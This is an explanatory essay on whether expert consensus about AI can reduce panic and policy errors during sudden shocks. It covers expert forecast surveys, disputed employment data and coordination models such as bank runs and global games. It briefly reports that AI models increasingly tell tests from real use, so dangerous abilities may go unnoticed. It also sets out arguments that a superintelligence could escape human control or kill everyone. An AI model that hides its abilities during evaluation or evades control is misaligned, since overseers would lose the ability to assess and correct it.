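# Expert consensus and coordinated response during rapid AI-driven change

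## What is being asked for when people call for a consensus on AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is changing faster than the people who study it can agree on what it does and where it is going. Since 2023, governments and researchers have responded with international scientific reports, a United Nations panel, joint statements and proposals for handling an AI emergency. The people behind these efforts want different things, but most rely on some version of the argument that qualified people should reach a shared judgement about AI before a sudden event, because governments will otherwise respond badly.

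Taken apart, the argument makes five claims:

1. AI brings shocks, sudden events that force decisions within hours to weeks.
2. Experts disagree about what AI does and what it will do.
3. Their disagreement makes panic and policy errors more likely when a shock comes.
4. Experts can build a shared judgement in time for it to matter.
5. Governments and companies that had such a judgement would act on it together.

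One can accept some of these and reject the rest. Someone might agree that experts are divided and still think that governments blunder in a crisis for other reasons, such as elections or a lack of staff. The words "in time" also matter a great deal. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) describes a group of technical and social scientists who came together in the 1950s and 1960s to oppose missile defences. The group kept a high level of agreement on concrete policy goals, built links with Soviet scientists, and helped set the stage for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. This is decent evidence that agreement among experts can help rival governments act together, but not that they can do it quickly. The case also can't test whether experts have more influence as a united front, because Stix and Maas openly assume this and chose the case to illustrate it.

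### The terms

Expert consensus is general agreement among the qualified people in a field, reached by weighing evidence. It need not be unanimous. Climate scientists have a consensus that human emissions are warming the planet, though a few dissent. A long list of signatures on a letter is weaker than a consensus, because it shows who endorsed a statement but not how they weighed the evidence.

A shock can be a model release, a market fall, a cyberattack or an alarming disclosure. In May 2017, for example, the WannaCry computer worm spread around the world within a day, locked hospital computers in Britain and left officials no time to commission a study. Chatham House, a London policy institute, highlights the role of direct channels between technical experts in the response. A slow decline in entry-level jobs would not be a shock, though it might do more damage than a worm.

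Panic means acting out of fear in ways that leave people worse off. A traveller who drives a thousand miles instead of flying because a plane crash is in the news has panicked, since driving is more dangerous. Fear alone is not panic, because it can be justified and lead people to act sensibly. A bank run is not always panic either. Depositors who withdraw their savings from a shaky bank may be acting rationally, even though their withdrawals together sink it, because those who wait may get nothing.

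A policy error is a decision that was poor given what people could have known when they made it. It can do too much or too little, come too late, or address the wrong cause. There was a near miss in November 2001, when airline safety was under intense scrutiny and the American Academy of Pediatrics proposed that every infant on a plane should have a separate seat. A column in The Fulcrum calls the proposal a "panic policy". The US aviation regulator let children under two fly on a parent's lap because the price of an extra ticket would have led some families to drive instead, which it judged far more dangerous. The regulator had already done this analysis, so adopting the proposal would have been an error and not just bad luck.

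In a coordination problem, each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose an AI company would slow down if its rivals did, but would lose its customers by slowing down alone. An announcement that every company sees, and knows the others see, could then change what all of them do. If the company would rather race ahead whatever its rivals do, no announcement will help, and something has to change its incentives. People who hope a consensus will produce coordinated action are assuming, often without saying so, that AI is closer to the first case.

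### Agreement about what?

People use the word "consensus" for several kinds of agreement, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), the political theorists Dryzek and Niemeyer distinguish agreement on values, on beliefs about what a policy would do, and on which policy to choose. Their example is a disputed road through a rainforest in northern Australia. One group wants the road kept open because it cares most about access for the local community and believes the road is the best way to provide it. Someone who shared that value but thought the road did little for access could reasonably want it closed.

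For AI it helps to split beliefs further, into facts that people can check now and forecasts that they cannot. Take jobs.

- **Facts.** The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's new scientific body, cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. It also cites Danish data with effects near zero. Both findings may be correct, since the two countries have very different labour markets.
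- **Forecasts.** Economists split here, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others argue that automation could cut employment and wages substantially.
- **Values.** How much growth should a country give up to protect the people who lose out? No employment data will answer that.
- **What to do.** The options include retraining, new taxes, slower deployment and leaving things alone.

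Two economists can accept both sets of employment figures and make opposite forecasts from them, or make the same forecast and want different policies. People also sometimes agree on an action while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Lawyers call this an incompletely theorized agreement, and Stix and Maas recommend it for AI policy when a dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example.

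A more modest goal is also possible. Dryzek and Niemeyer use "meta-consensus" to mean agreement about the nature of a disagreement. Each side accepts that the other's values are legitimate or that its beliefs are credible, and both agree on what they are choosing between. This might be quite useful to a government, which would at least know which disputes were serious.

### From evidence to consensus

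*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, an October 2025 paper by the Stanford researcher Bommasani, divides the scientific work behind good policy into three stages. Its main proposal is that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should take on the last stage.

Evidence generation is the production of findings by academics, companies, journalists and others. NeurIPS alone received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet some basic facts remained unclear, including what people use large AI models for.

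Evidence synthesis means collecting and summarising what studies show, including where they conflict, without trying to make the experts agree. Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best example of such a synthesis for AI policy. Its first edition had 96 expert authors.

Consensus formation is a deliberate process in which experts who disagree try to reach a common position or state exactly where they differ. One of Bommasani's examples shows how this goes beyond synthesis. A law on advanced AI needs a rule for which models it covers. President Biden's executive order used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training computation. Some researchers think a rule like this works if regulators design it well. Others call it a poor proxy for risk, and still others would use it only alongside other measures.

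A synthesis would only describe these positions. Consensus formation would bring together the people who hold them to look for options that nobody had seriously considered, such as thresholds based on the company instead of the model. They would also have to weigh training computation, which is easy to measure but may track risk badly, against data on how people use a model, which track risk better but are harder to get. The group might produce a recommendation or a precise account of what still divides it, and either would count as a result.

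Bommasani found "a complete void" in AI policy for this last stage. He thought the International AI Safety Report shouldn't fill it, because the report already took over a hundred people many months and should stick to synthesis. He also considered the international AI summits too political. U.S. Vice President Kamala Harris talked about addressing the full spectrum of AI risk at the 2023 summit, but her successor, J.D. Vance, said at the 2025 summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

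Bommasani wrote this before the UN panel took shape, and described the panel's function in a footnote as unclear and its future as possibly in jeopardy. The panel published its first report in July 2026. Its mandate is to document consensus and disagreement, which makes its work a scientific assessment, meaning a report in which appointed experts judge the state of knowledge for governments, usually without recommending policy. But the 40 members also describe the report as a broad consensus among themselves, with no member bound to every point, so they must have formed some consensus while producing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published a month later, summarises points of agreement among AI researchers on the narrower question of what safety research to do. "Complete void" is therefore too strong now. But there still seems to be no standing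 process whose main job is to work on a disputed policy question until the experts either agree or can explain why they don't.

Bommasani expected the objection that AI researchers disagree too much to reach a consensus. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. For example, experts already broadly agree that the danger of openly released AI models should be judged by what those models add to existing dangers, even though they dispute how much that is. His answer seems right to me about agreeing on procedures, but the climate comparison also suggests that consensus on AI could be slow, since agreement among climate scientists took sustained effort over many years.

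### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues built their report around what they call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act on AI while evidence is limited may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may act too late to protect society.

The dilemma arises because AI capabilities grow faster than evidence about them can be gathered. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times as long between one annual report and the next. Evidence about effects on society takes time to collect, and some evidence is getting harder to collect. Bengio and colleagues note that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Companies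 also hold much of the relevant information and have commercial reasons not to share it.

The wording of the dilemma has changed over time. The first edition of the safety report, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes, warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 edition includes both the risk of acting too early and the risk of acting too late. The UN panel's version, from July 2026, mentions only the second risk, that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to decide. Put that way, it is hardly a dilemma and becomes an argument for speed. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, drew that conclusion on the day of publication, telling governments "Do not wait" in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy. It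 calls the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and points to harder tests, methods for looking inside models and monitoring after release.

A consensus does not create new evidence, so it can ease the dilemma only indirectly. Experts can tell governments how far they can rely on the existing evidence, and agree in advance on what finding would justify acting. But reaching agreement takes months, which adds to the wait.

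### Who is calling for what

Some scientists want consensus to be a condition for developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms humans at nearly everything until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories ranging from the AI pioneer Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon. Continued disagreement among experts would keep this ban in place, whereas in most other proposals it delays action.

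Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'We are driving in the fog'* that more than 200 economists, while admitting their ignorance, called for action in a July 2026 statement urging work on the economics of AI and on institutions to steer it. The UN wants a common body of evidence for every government because governments are making consequential decisions with "often conflicting sources of evidence" (United Nations, 2026). Tribe (2026) reports in *Should we put the brakes on AI?* that the heads of AI companies called in September 2026 for international cooperation to slow development and set safety standards, after a series of AI hacking incidents.

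Others put preparation ahead of agreement. Chatham House (2026) wants governments to decide in advance what conditions would trigger emergency powers, and to plan how to explain an AI crisis to the public without causing panic. The online essay *You (yes you) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* urges individuals to have detailed plans ready for the moment when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in the world, as the pandemic did. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* warns that many groups are counting on such a moment to advance their cause but have prepared poorly for it.

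The objections come from opposite directions. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues that meeting every advance in AI with "panic and heavier regulation" could smother the technology before anyone understands its benefits. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the UN panel, supports the scientific work but objects to the tone of the debate. "Investing in fear is not that helpful", she said in New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, takes nearly the opposite view, though by "panic" he means something closer to justified alarm. He describes one camp of experts who have dismissed AI for a decade and kept being wrong, and another whose wild-sounding predictions kept coming true. If that account is fair, a consensus halfway between the two camps would be less accurate than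 the second camp's view.

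## How far do experts disagree about AI, and about what?

Bregman's two camps exist, but most experts who answer surveys seem to belong to neither. The best ongoing record of their views is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its members include computer scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers. The institute also asks the same questions of the general public and of "superforecasters", people with very good records at predicting political events.

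### What experts forecast

LEAP uses the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the April and May 2026 wave, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of ranking at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. The remaining 30% or so is the chance that AI's effect will be smaller than electricity's.

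Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups halved, though no one had tried to bring their views together. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

Dates are much less certain. LEAP asks its experts whether most of them will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning affordable AI that beats highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert thought this 80% likely. If it happens, the median guess for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

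Experts' estimates of the danger from AI depend heavily on how fast it progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts collected in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Two people who accept both numbers could still disagree about the overall risk because they expect different speeds. For a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050, while the public gave 35%.

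Experts also expect large benefits. Their median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 95 years with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers June and July 2026.

Pooled forecasts of this kind can look similarly wide whether two experts are each certain of a different date or both equally unsure about the same forty-year range. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) separated disagreement from uncertainty and found that about half of the variation came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even a consensus process that resolved every disagreement would therefore leave governments with a lot of uncertainty, because the experts' own uncertainty would remain.

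Experts can also agree and be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Those who overestimated it were mostly heads of AI companies, and they did so only slightly. In April 2026, the best AI system could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about 1.5 hours. The median expert in the LEAP survey expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

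The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of experts. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. But they gave even odds that machines could fully take over every occupation only by 2116. Nobody has a good explanation for the 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions, and it's a reason not to read much into any single date. The Forecasting Research Institute also had trouble with wording in *Introducing LEAP*, where it misreported a question about what the LEAP panel itself would later conclude. Readers found the error, and the institute corrected it.

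### What economists expect

Economists and AI specialists disagree less about jobs than their reputation suggests. beSpacific's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 leading economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 ordinary people. According to the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, most of the economists expected growth to pick up a bit but stay close to its historical pattern, and the AI specialists expected much the same. The economists thought rapid AI progress was unlikely but plausible. If it happened, they expected faster growth, more inequality and the loss of millions of jobs.

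About 62.6% of American adults were in the labour force in 2025. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives economists' median forecasts for 2050 as 59.2% with slow AI progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. Within the rapid scenario alone, their uncertainty ran from 45.5% to 61.0%, a range almost four times as wide as the gap between the two medians. So even if these economists knew how fast AI would advance, they would still be very unsure how it would affect work.

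Economists also disagree about the nearer future. When Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) asked its panel what AI would do to US employment over the next year, 52% expected at least a mild drag, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect. But nearly all of them expected AI to raise productivity over the next three years.

### A dispute over evidence: young workers

A team at Stanford University found the fall in young people's employment in the United States that the UN panel cites. The newest version of their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), puts the fall at 19%. The near-zero Danish result comes from a 2025 study by the economists Humlum and Vestergaard. People often cite the two studies against each other, although they measure quite different things.

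Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records from a fixed set of American firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers the exposed groups had at the start, they now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have if they had grown as fast as the other groups.

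The same calculation gave 15% on data up to July 2025, so the gap has widened by four points in about a year. (The 16% that also circulates came from a statistical model that adjusts for changes at each firm, and isn't comparable.)

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in AI-exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found almost no difference in either between workers who had adopted AI chatbots and those who had not.

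Suppose a firm that used to hire ten graduates a year now hires eight, while existing staff keep the same pay and hours. A researcher who studies the existing staff will find no effect, one who counts young employees will find a decline, and both will be right. The American pattern is similar, in that the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than from people losing or leaving their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across all occupations in their sample.

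Brynjolfsson and colleagues list other problems with comparing adopters and non-adopters. Firms that adopt AI may already differ from those that don't. A firm might also stop hiring juniors before it adopts AI, because it expects AI to do their work soon. And if AI changes the whole market for graduates, it affects both groups, so the difference between them can be zero even when the effect is large. Timing probably matters too, since the Danish surveys ended in 2024 and the American gap has kept growing.

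None of this proves that AI caused the American gap, and the researchers who found the gap don't claim it did. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the new version, gives reasons to suspect AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is largest where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them. Their earlier *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) also argues against the interest-rate explanation. The researchers give reasons for doubt too. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

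It also shrinks when they account for how much education an occupation requires, which is hard to interpret. Perhaps something other than AI hurt graduates' job prospects. But AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that formal education teaches, so it may affect hiring in an occupation because of the education required. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. More months of data will help with some of these doubts, and the team now updates its main results monthly.

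### Where the arguments part ways

Economists can argue over the same payroll data, but disputes about the long-run future are harder to pin down because people on opposite sides often seem to be answering different questions. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first circulated in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to find the exact claims on which opposing arguments conflict.

The researchers took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They had language models break each guest's statements about AI risk into a conclusion and its premises, including premises the argument needed but the speaker left unstated. Each premise was one of five kinds: a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. The researchers then paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic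 one on the same topic, checked whether the two conclusions conflicted, and traced any conflict to its roots. A root is a disagreement that would remain even if the two speakers settled all their others.

| Debate | Opposed pairs whose conclusions conflict | Cause and effect | Forecasts | Current facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction and similar risks | 82% | 40% | 26% | 19% | 11% |
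| Jobs | 37% | 38% | 48% | 8% | 7% |
| Human relationships | 26% | 42% | 11% | 7% | 33% |

The last four columns show the share of disagreements of each type, except for definitions, which make up the small remainder. In all three debates, facts are a much smaller share of the disagreements than of the arguments. Values matter most in the debate about AI companions, but that debate is small and the excess is not statistically significant.

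The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a mistake. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and defences to keep up, with people's AI assistants blocking manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible, because extremely complex software would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more, and humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

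OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate some jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread without help from policy, a question that evidence could inform. They also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action to protect those who lose out, which evidence couldn't inform.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and language models sorted their arguments, though two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 they checked. A more serious worry is that guests in a friendly interview might not state their values. Koçak and colleagues answer that their method recovers unstated values. They add that an earlier project, in which opposed experts argued for months, also found that causal models and forecasts drove the disagreement. This reply is fairly persuasive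 for conclusions about risk, but less so for policy. Two guests could agree entirely about the risk and still disagree about whether to ban something, and a study of risk arguments would mostly not capture that disagreement.

### Bottlenecks or takeover

Much of the disagreement about the speed of AI-driven change is about what happens between a breakthrough and its effects on the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinion by whether people take seriously AI's potential to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They place many AI company heads and some of the industry's harshest critics among those who see the potential but neglect the bottlenecks, because both groups expect superintelligence to overcome them. People with the opposite view focus on the bottlenecks and try to protect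 existing institutions from AI.

Kapoor and colleagues want more people to identify the bottlenecks that limit AI's effects and also ask how to ease them. In medicine, for example, an enthusiast might predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic might answer that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the bottleneck but think the useful next question is whether trials can be made faster and still be safe.

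Two of the three had earlier argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is a "normal" technology, a category in which they include electricity. Electricity is level 8 on LEAP's scale, the level that more than half of the experts who answered both waves now consider most likely for AI. They are therefore close to the middle of expert opinion on how much AI will matter. They disagree with the other side about how fast the change will happen and who will stay in control.

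The other side includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It also includes insiders such as Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes Coxon's warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". The median LEAP expert put the chance of even the lesser catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, assuming rapid progress. Coxon is therefore an outlier, but Todd's scoring is a reason not to dismiss people just for being far from the median.

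Forecasts of a sudden takeover often rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up the research further. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but think most measurements of it are misleading. AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check, and they see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" them. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. If agents start to pass, Kapoor and colleagues' position will be much harder to defend. Predictions of an imminent takeoff will look weaker if agents keep failing even as scores on checkable tasks climb.

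### What evidence could settle

There is more common ground than the public argument suggests. Nearly all sides now seem to accept that:

- AI is a major general-purpose technology and will keep improving quickly.
- AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) describes the latest American figures in September as showing no surge in losses due to AI.
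- Faster progress is more dangerous, because it leaves less time to adapt. Optimists and pessimists on LEAP both gave this reason.
- Human extinction would be unacceptable. This may seem too obvious to list, but it means that the two sides of the fiercest debate mostly want the same thing.

Some of the remaining disagreements can be tested within a year or two. Better data can show whether AI is causing the weak hiring of young Americans, and repeated tests can show whether AI agents can do open-ended research. Whether people can keep control of a superintelligence is also a factual question, but the evidence dilemma is worst here because nobody can observe the answer until someone builds one. Experiments on weaker systems provide some evidence, but experts disagree about how well those results apply to a superintelligence.

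No amount of data would settle some other disputes. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman could accept a study's finding that AI companions make people less lonely and still think that time with a human is better. People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof, which matters more for policy. Suppose two ministers agree on all the facts, including the 10% chance of catastrophe that the median expert gives for rapid progress. One wants to stop developers because she thinks they must show that a system is safe before they build it. The other thinks the state must show that a system is dangerous before it interferes, and he doesn't consider a 10% chance sufficient.

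Yudkowsky and Soares take the lack of consensus itself as evidence that AI is an immature field, closer to alchemy than to engineering. Engineers in a mature field can explain why a bridge will stand, and other engineers can check the explanation. They argue that if leading AI researchers can't agree on whether their creation might kill everyone, nobody understands it well enough to build it safely.

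A sceptic could reply that if nobody understands superintelligence, then nobody can say that it would kill everyone, and the book's title is as overconfident as the reassurances it criticises. Experts in older fields also often disagree about the future. Economics is more than two centuries old, and economists still can't agree on next year's employment. On this view, much of the disagreement about AI reflects how hard it is to forecast what societies will do, and is weak evidence about the state of the engineering.

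The sceptic is right that disagreement alone can't show that AI is deadly. But if the question is whether to go ahead, Yudkowsky and Soares don't need it to show that. Passengers would be foolish to board a plane if its engineers disagreed about whether it could land, even if none of them could prove that it would crash. The comparison works only if the burden of proof is on developers, which the two sides also dispute.

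## Why might disagreement among experts make a shock worse?

A government that can't tell which engineers to believe can usually wait for more evidence. In a shock, governments, investors and companies have only days or hours, and each has to guess what the others will do. Economists have studied such situations for decades, mostly in banking and currency markets. Their models show how people who each act sensibly can together produce a disaster. In most of these models, the extent of disagreement matters less than whether people can see what everyone else knows.

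### How a sound bank can fail

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, built the standard model of a bank run. A bank lets people withdraw their deposits at any time but invests the money in projects that take a long time to pay off. If it has to stop the projects early, it loses the profit.

To illustrate the model with made-up numbers, suppose 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank's projects turn each dollar into $1.50 if they run to the end, but return only the original dollar if the bank stops them early. The bank promises $1.10 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share whatever is left at the end. Twenty depositors turn out to need their money early. If only those twenty withdraw, the bank pays them $22, the remaining $78 grows to $117, and each of the other 80 gets about $1.46, so none of them has a reason to withdraw early.

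Now suppose that everyone expects everyone else to withdraw. The bank can raise only $100 by stopping all its projects, but it owes $110. It pays the first 90 people in the queue and then runs out. Anyone who waited gets nothing, so rushing to the bank is sensible. With these numbers, waiting stops being worthwhile once 73 depositors withdraw.

Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning nobody could do better by acting differently on their own. Almost anything that changes people's expectations can move them from the good outcome to the bad one. Diamond and Dybvig's examples are a bad earnings report, a run on another bank, a negative government forecast and even sunspots.

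Nobody in this model disagrees about the bank, because every depositor knows its projects carry no risk. If a panel of experts unanimously declared the bank sound, depositors would learn nothing new, and the run could still happen. Diamond and Dybvig's remedies change what people stand to lose. If the bank commits in advance to stop paying after 50 withdrawals, it will always have enough left to make waiting worthwhile, so no one has a reason to join a run. This works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people will really need their money. Deposit insurance has a similar effect, and if people believe the promise, the government may never have to pay.

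The same thing can happen to any business whose lenders can withdraw their money faster than it can raise cash. If an AI company paid for its data centres with short-term loans, an alarming disclosure could lead each lender to refuse to renew for fear that the others would. The company could then fail even if it could eventually have repaid everyone.

### A threshold for collapse

Diamond and Dybvig's model allows two outcomes and can't predict which will happen. Economists can often predict the outcome with a global game, a model in which each person sees slightly different information about the same situation. Morris and Shin (2000) survey the theory, which they helped develop, in *Global Games*. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007) use a particularly simple version in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*.

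An institution of strength *s* falls if the share of people who run is at least *s*. At a strength of 0.5, for example, it falls if at least half of them run. Compared with staying, someone who runs loses *c* whether or not the institution falls, and gains 1 if it does. Someone who gets out before a collapse is better off than someone who stays, but both might have preferred that the institution survive.

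Suppose the cost is 0.4, and everyone knows an institution's exact strength and knows that everyone else knows it. If that strength is between 0 and 1, the institution can either stand or fall. It falls if everyone runs and stands if no one does, and in both cases people made the right choice.

Now suppose each person has only a private estimate of the institution's strength, which is very accurate but not perfect. People with low estimates run and people with high estimates stay, so someone in between is undecided. She knows roughly how strong the institution is, but not whether most other people's estimates are slightly higher or lower than hers. As far as she can tell, the share of people who will run is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

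For the undecided person, the chance that at least half of people run is 50%, and the chance that at least 70% run is 30%. The institution falls if at least a share *s* of people run, so the chance that it falls is 1 minus *s*. Running is worth its cost of 0.4 if that chance is above 40%, which means that *s* is below 0.6. She is undecided, so her estimate of *s* must be 0.6. When estimates are precise, nearly everyone runs if the institution is weaker than that and stays if it is stronger.

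| Strength of the institution | Everyone knows it, and knows that the others do | Each person has only a precise private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | Falls | Falls |
| Between 0 and 0.6 | Can stand or fall | Falls |
| Between 0.6 and 1 | Can stand or fall | Stands |
| More than 1 | Stands | Stands |

An institution with a strength of 0.5 would survive even if 49% of people ran. Almost everyone has good evidence of this but still runs.

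*Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) models people who start with no shared information about an institution's strength. The institution can fall even when their private estimates barely differ, because no one can be sure what the others have seen. If no one tries to influence them, the threshold for collapse is 1 minus *c* whether those estimates are precise or vague. In this model, then, experts who narrowed their differences in private would not save any institution.

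The threshold does depend on two other things, the cost of leaving and the number of committed opponents. Fewer institutions fall when the cost of leaving is higher, and at a cost of 0.7 only those with strength below 0.3 do. Lukyanov and Makhmudova also add opponents who attack regardless of what they see. If these opponents make up a tenth of the population, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.64, so more institutions fall. They also let the institution and an opposition leader send competing messages, which people take at face value. When the institution is close to collapse, it stops sending messages while the opposition continues. If the same were true of rival experts in an AI scare, their messages would not cancel out, though real audiences are probably more suspicious than the people in the model.

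Lenders deciding whether to renew their loans to an AI company and hospitals deciding whether to drop an AI tool whose maker needs enough customers to pay for repairs could both be in this position. Or suppose 20 governments have agreed to share information about AI incidents, and the agreement collapses if ten of them leave. Leaving costs each government 40% of what it would save by getting out before a collapse. Even if each government gets a good private briefing after a frightening incident that the agreement can survive nine departures, the agreement will probably collapse.

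The model also covers joint action that people might want to succeed. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) applies it to political revolt, where the "run" is a protest. People who each see a personalised media feed have no shared measure of how discontented everyone is, so a regime can survive even when most people are angry with it. A joint slowdown of AI development would also need many companies to act at once. With the same cost of 0.4 and only private information, the slowdown would succeed only if it needed fewer than 60% of them to take part.

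### What a public announcement adds

People can all know a fact without knowing that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who have each heard that their teacher will be late, but who may each think that no other student knows. Once a student mentions it aloud, it becomes what philosophers call common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

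The political scientist Michael Chwe brought the idea into the study of collective action. In a guest column that Farrell (2015) posted as *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?*, Chwe describes millions of people who each want to join a march, but only if a million others march too. Telling each of them privately is not enough, because they also need to know that the others have heard. The column also reports a study in a Mexican village, where a radio drama against domestic violence changed attitudes when villagers heard it over a loudspeaker or at a community meeting, but had no significant effect on people who listened at home on a CD.

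Chwe argued in *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (1998) that this is why makers of "social" goods, which are more attractive when other people use them, advertise on popular and expensive television shows. Morris and Shin describe Chwe's evidence from the Super Bowl, the most watched American sports broadcast, where advertisers pay unusually high prices per viewer. The companies that pay this premium sell social goods such as computers. Battery makers have much less reason to care whether viewers know what other viewers have seen.

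In the threshold game, a public announcement can make it possible again for a weak institution to survive. Angeletos and colleagues show that the game is sure to have only one outcome exactly when the precision of private information is at least the square of the precision of public information, divided by 2π. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a typical error of 0.1 means a precision of 100.

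Suppose people's private estimates are typically off by 0.05, which is a precision of 400. A public report that is typically off by 0.2 has a precision of 25, and 25 squared divided by 2π is about 100. That is less than 400, so there is still only one outcome. If the report is typically off by 0.1, its precision is 100 and the same calculation gives about 1,600. That is more than 400, so more than one outcome is possible, at least for some findings. The report's errors are still twice as large as those in people's private estimates, and it is influential mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has read it.

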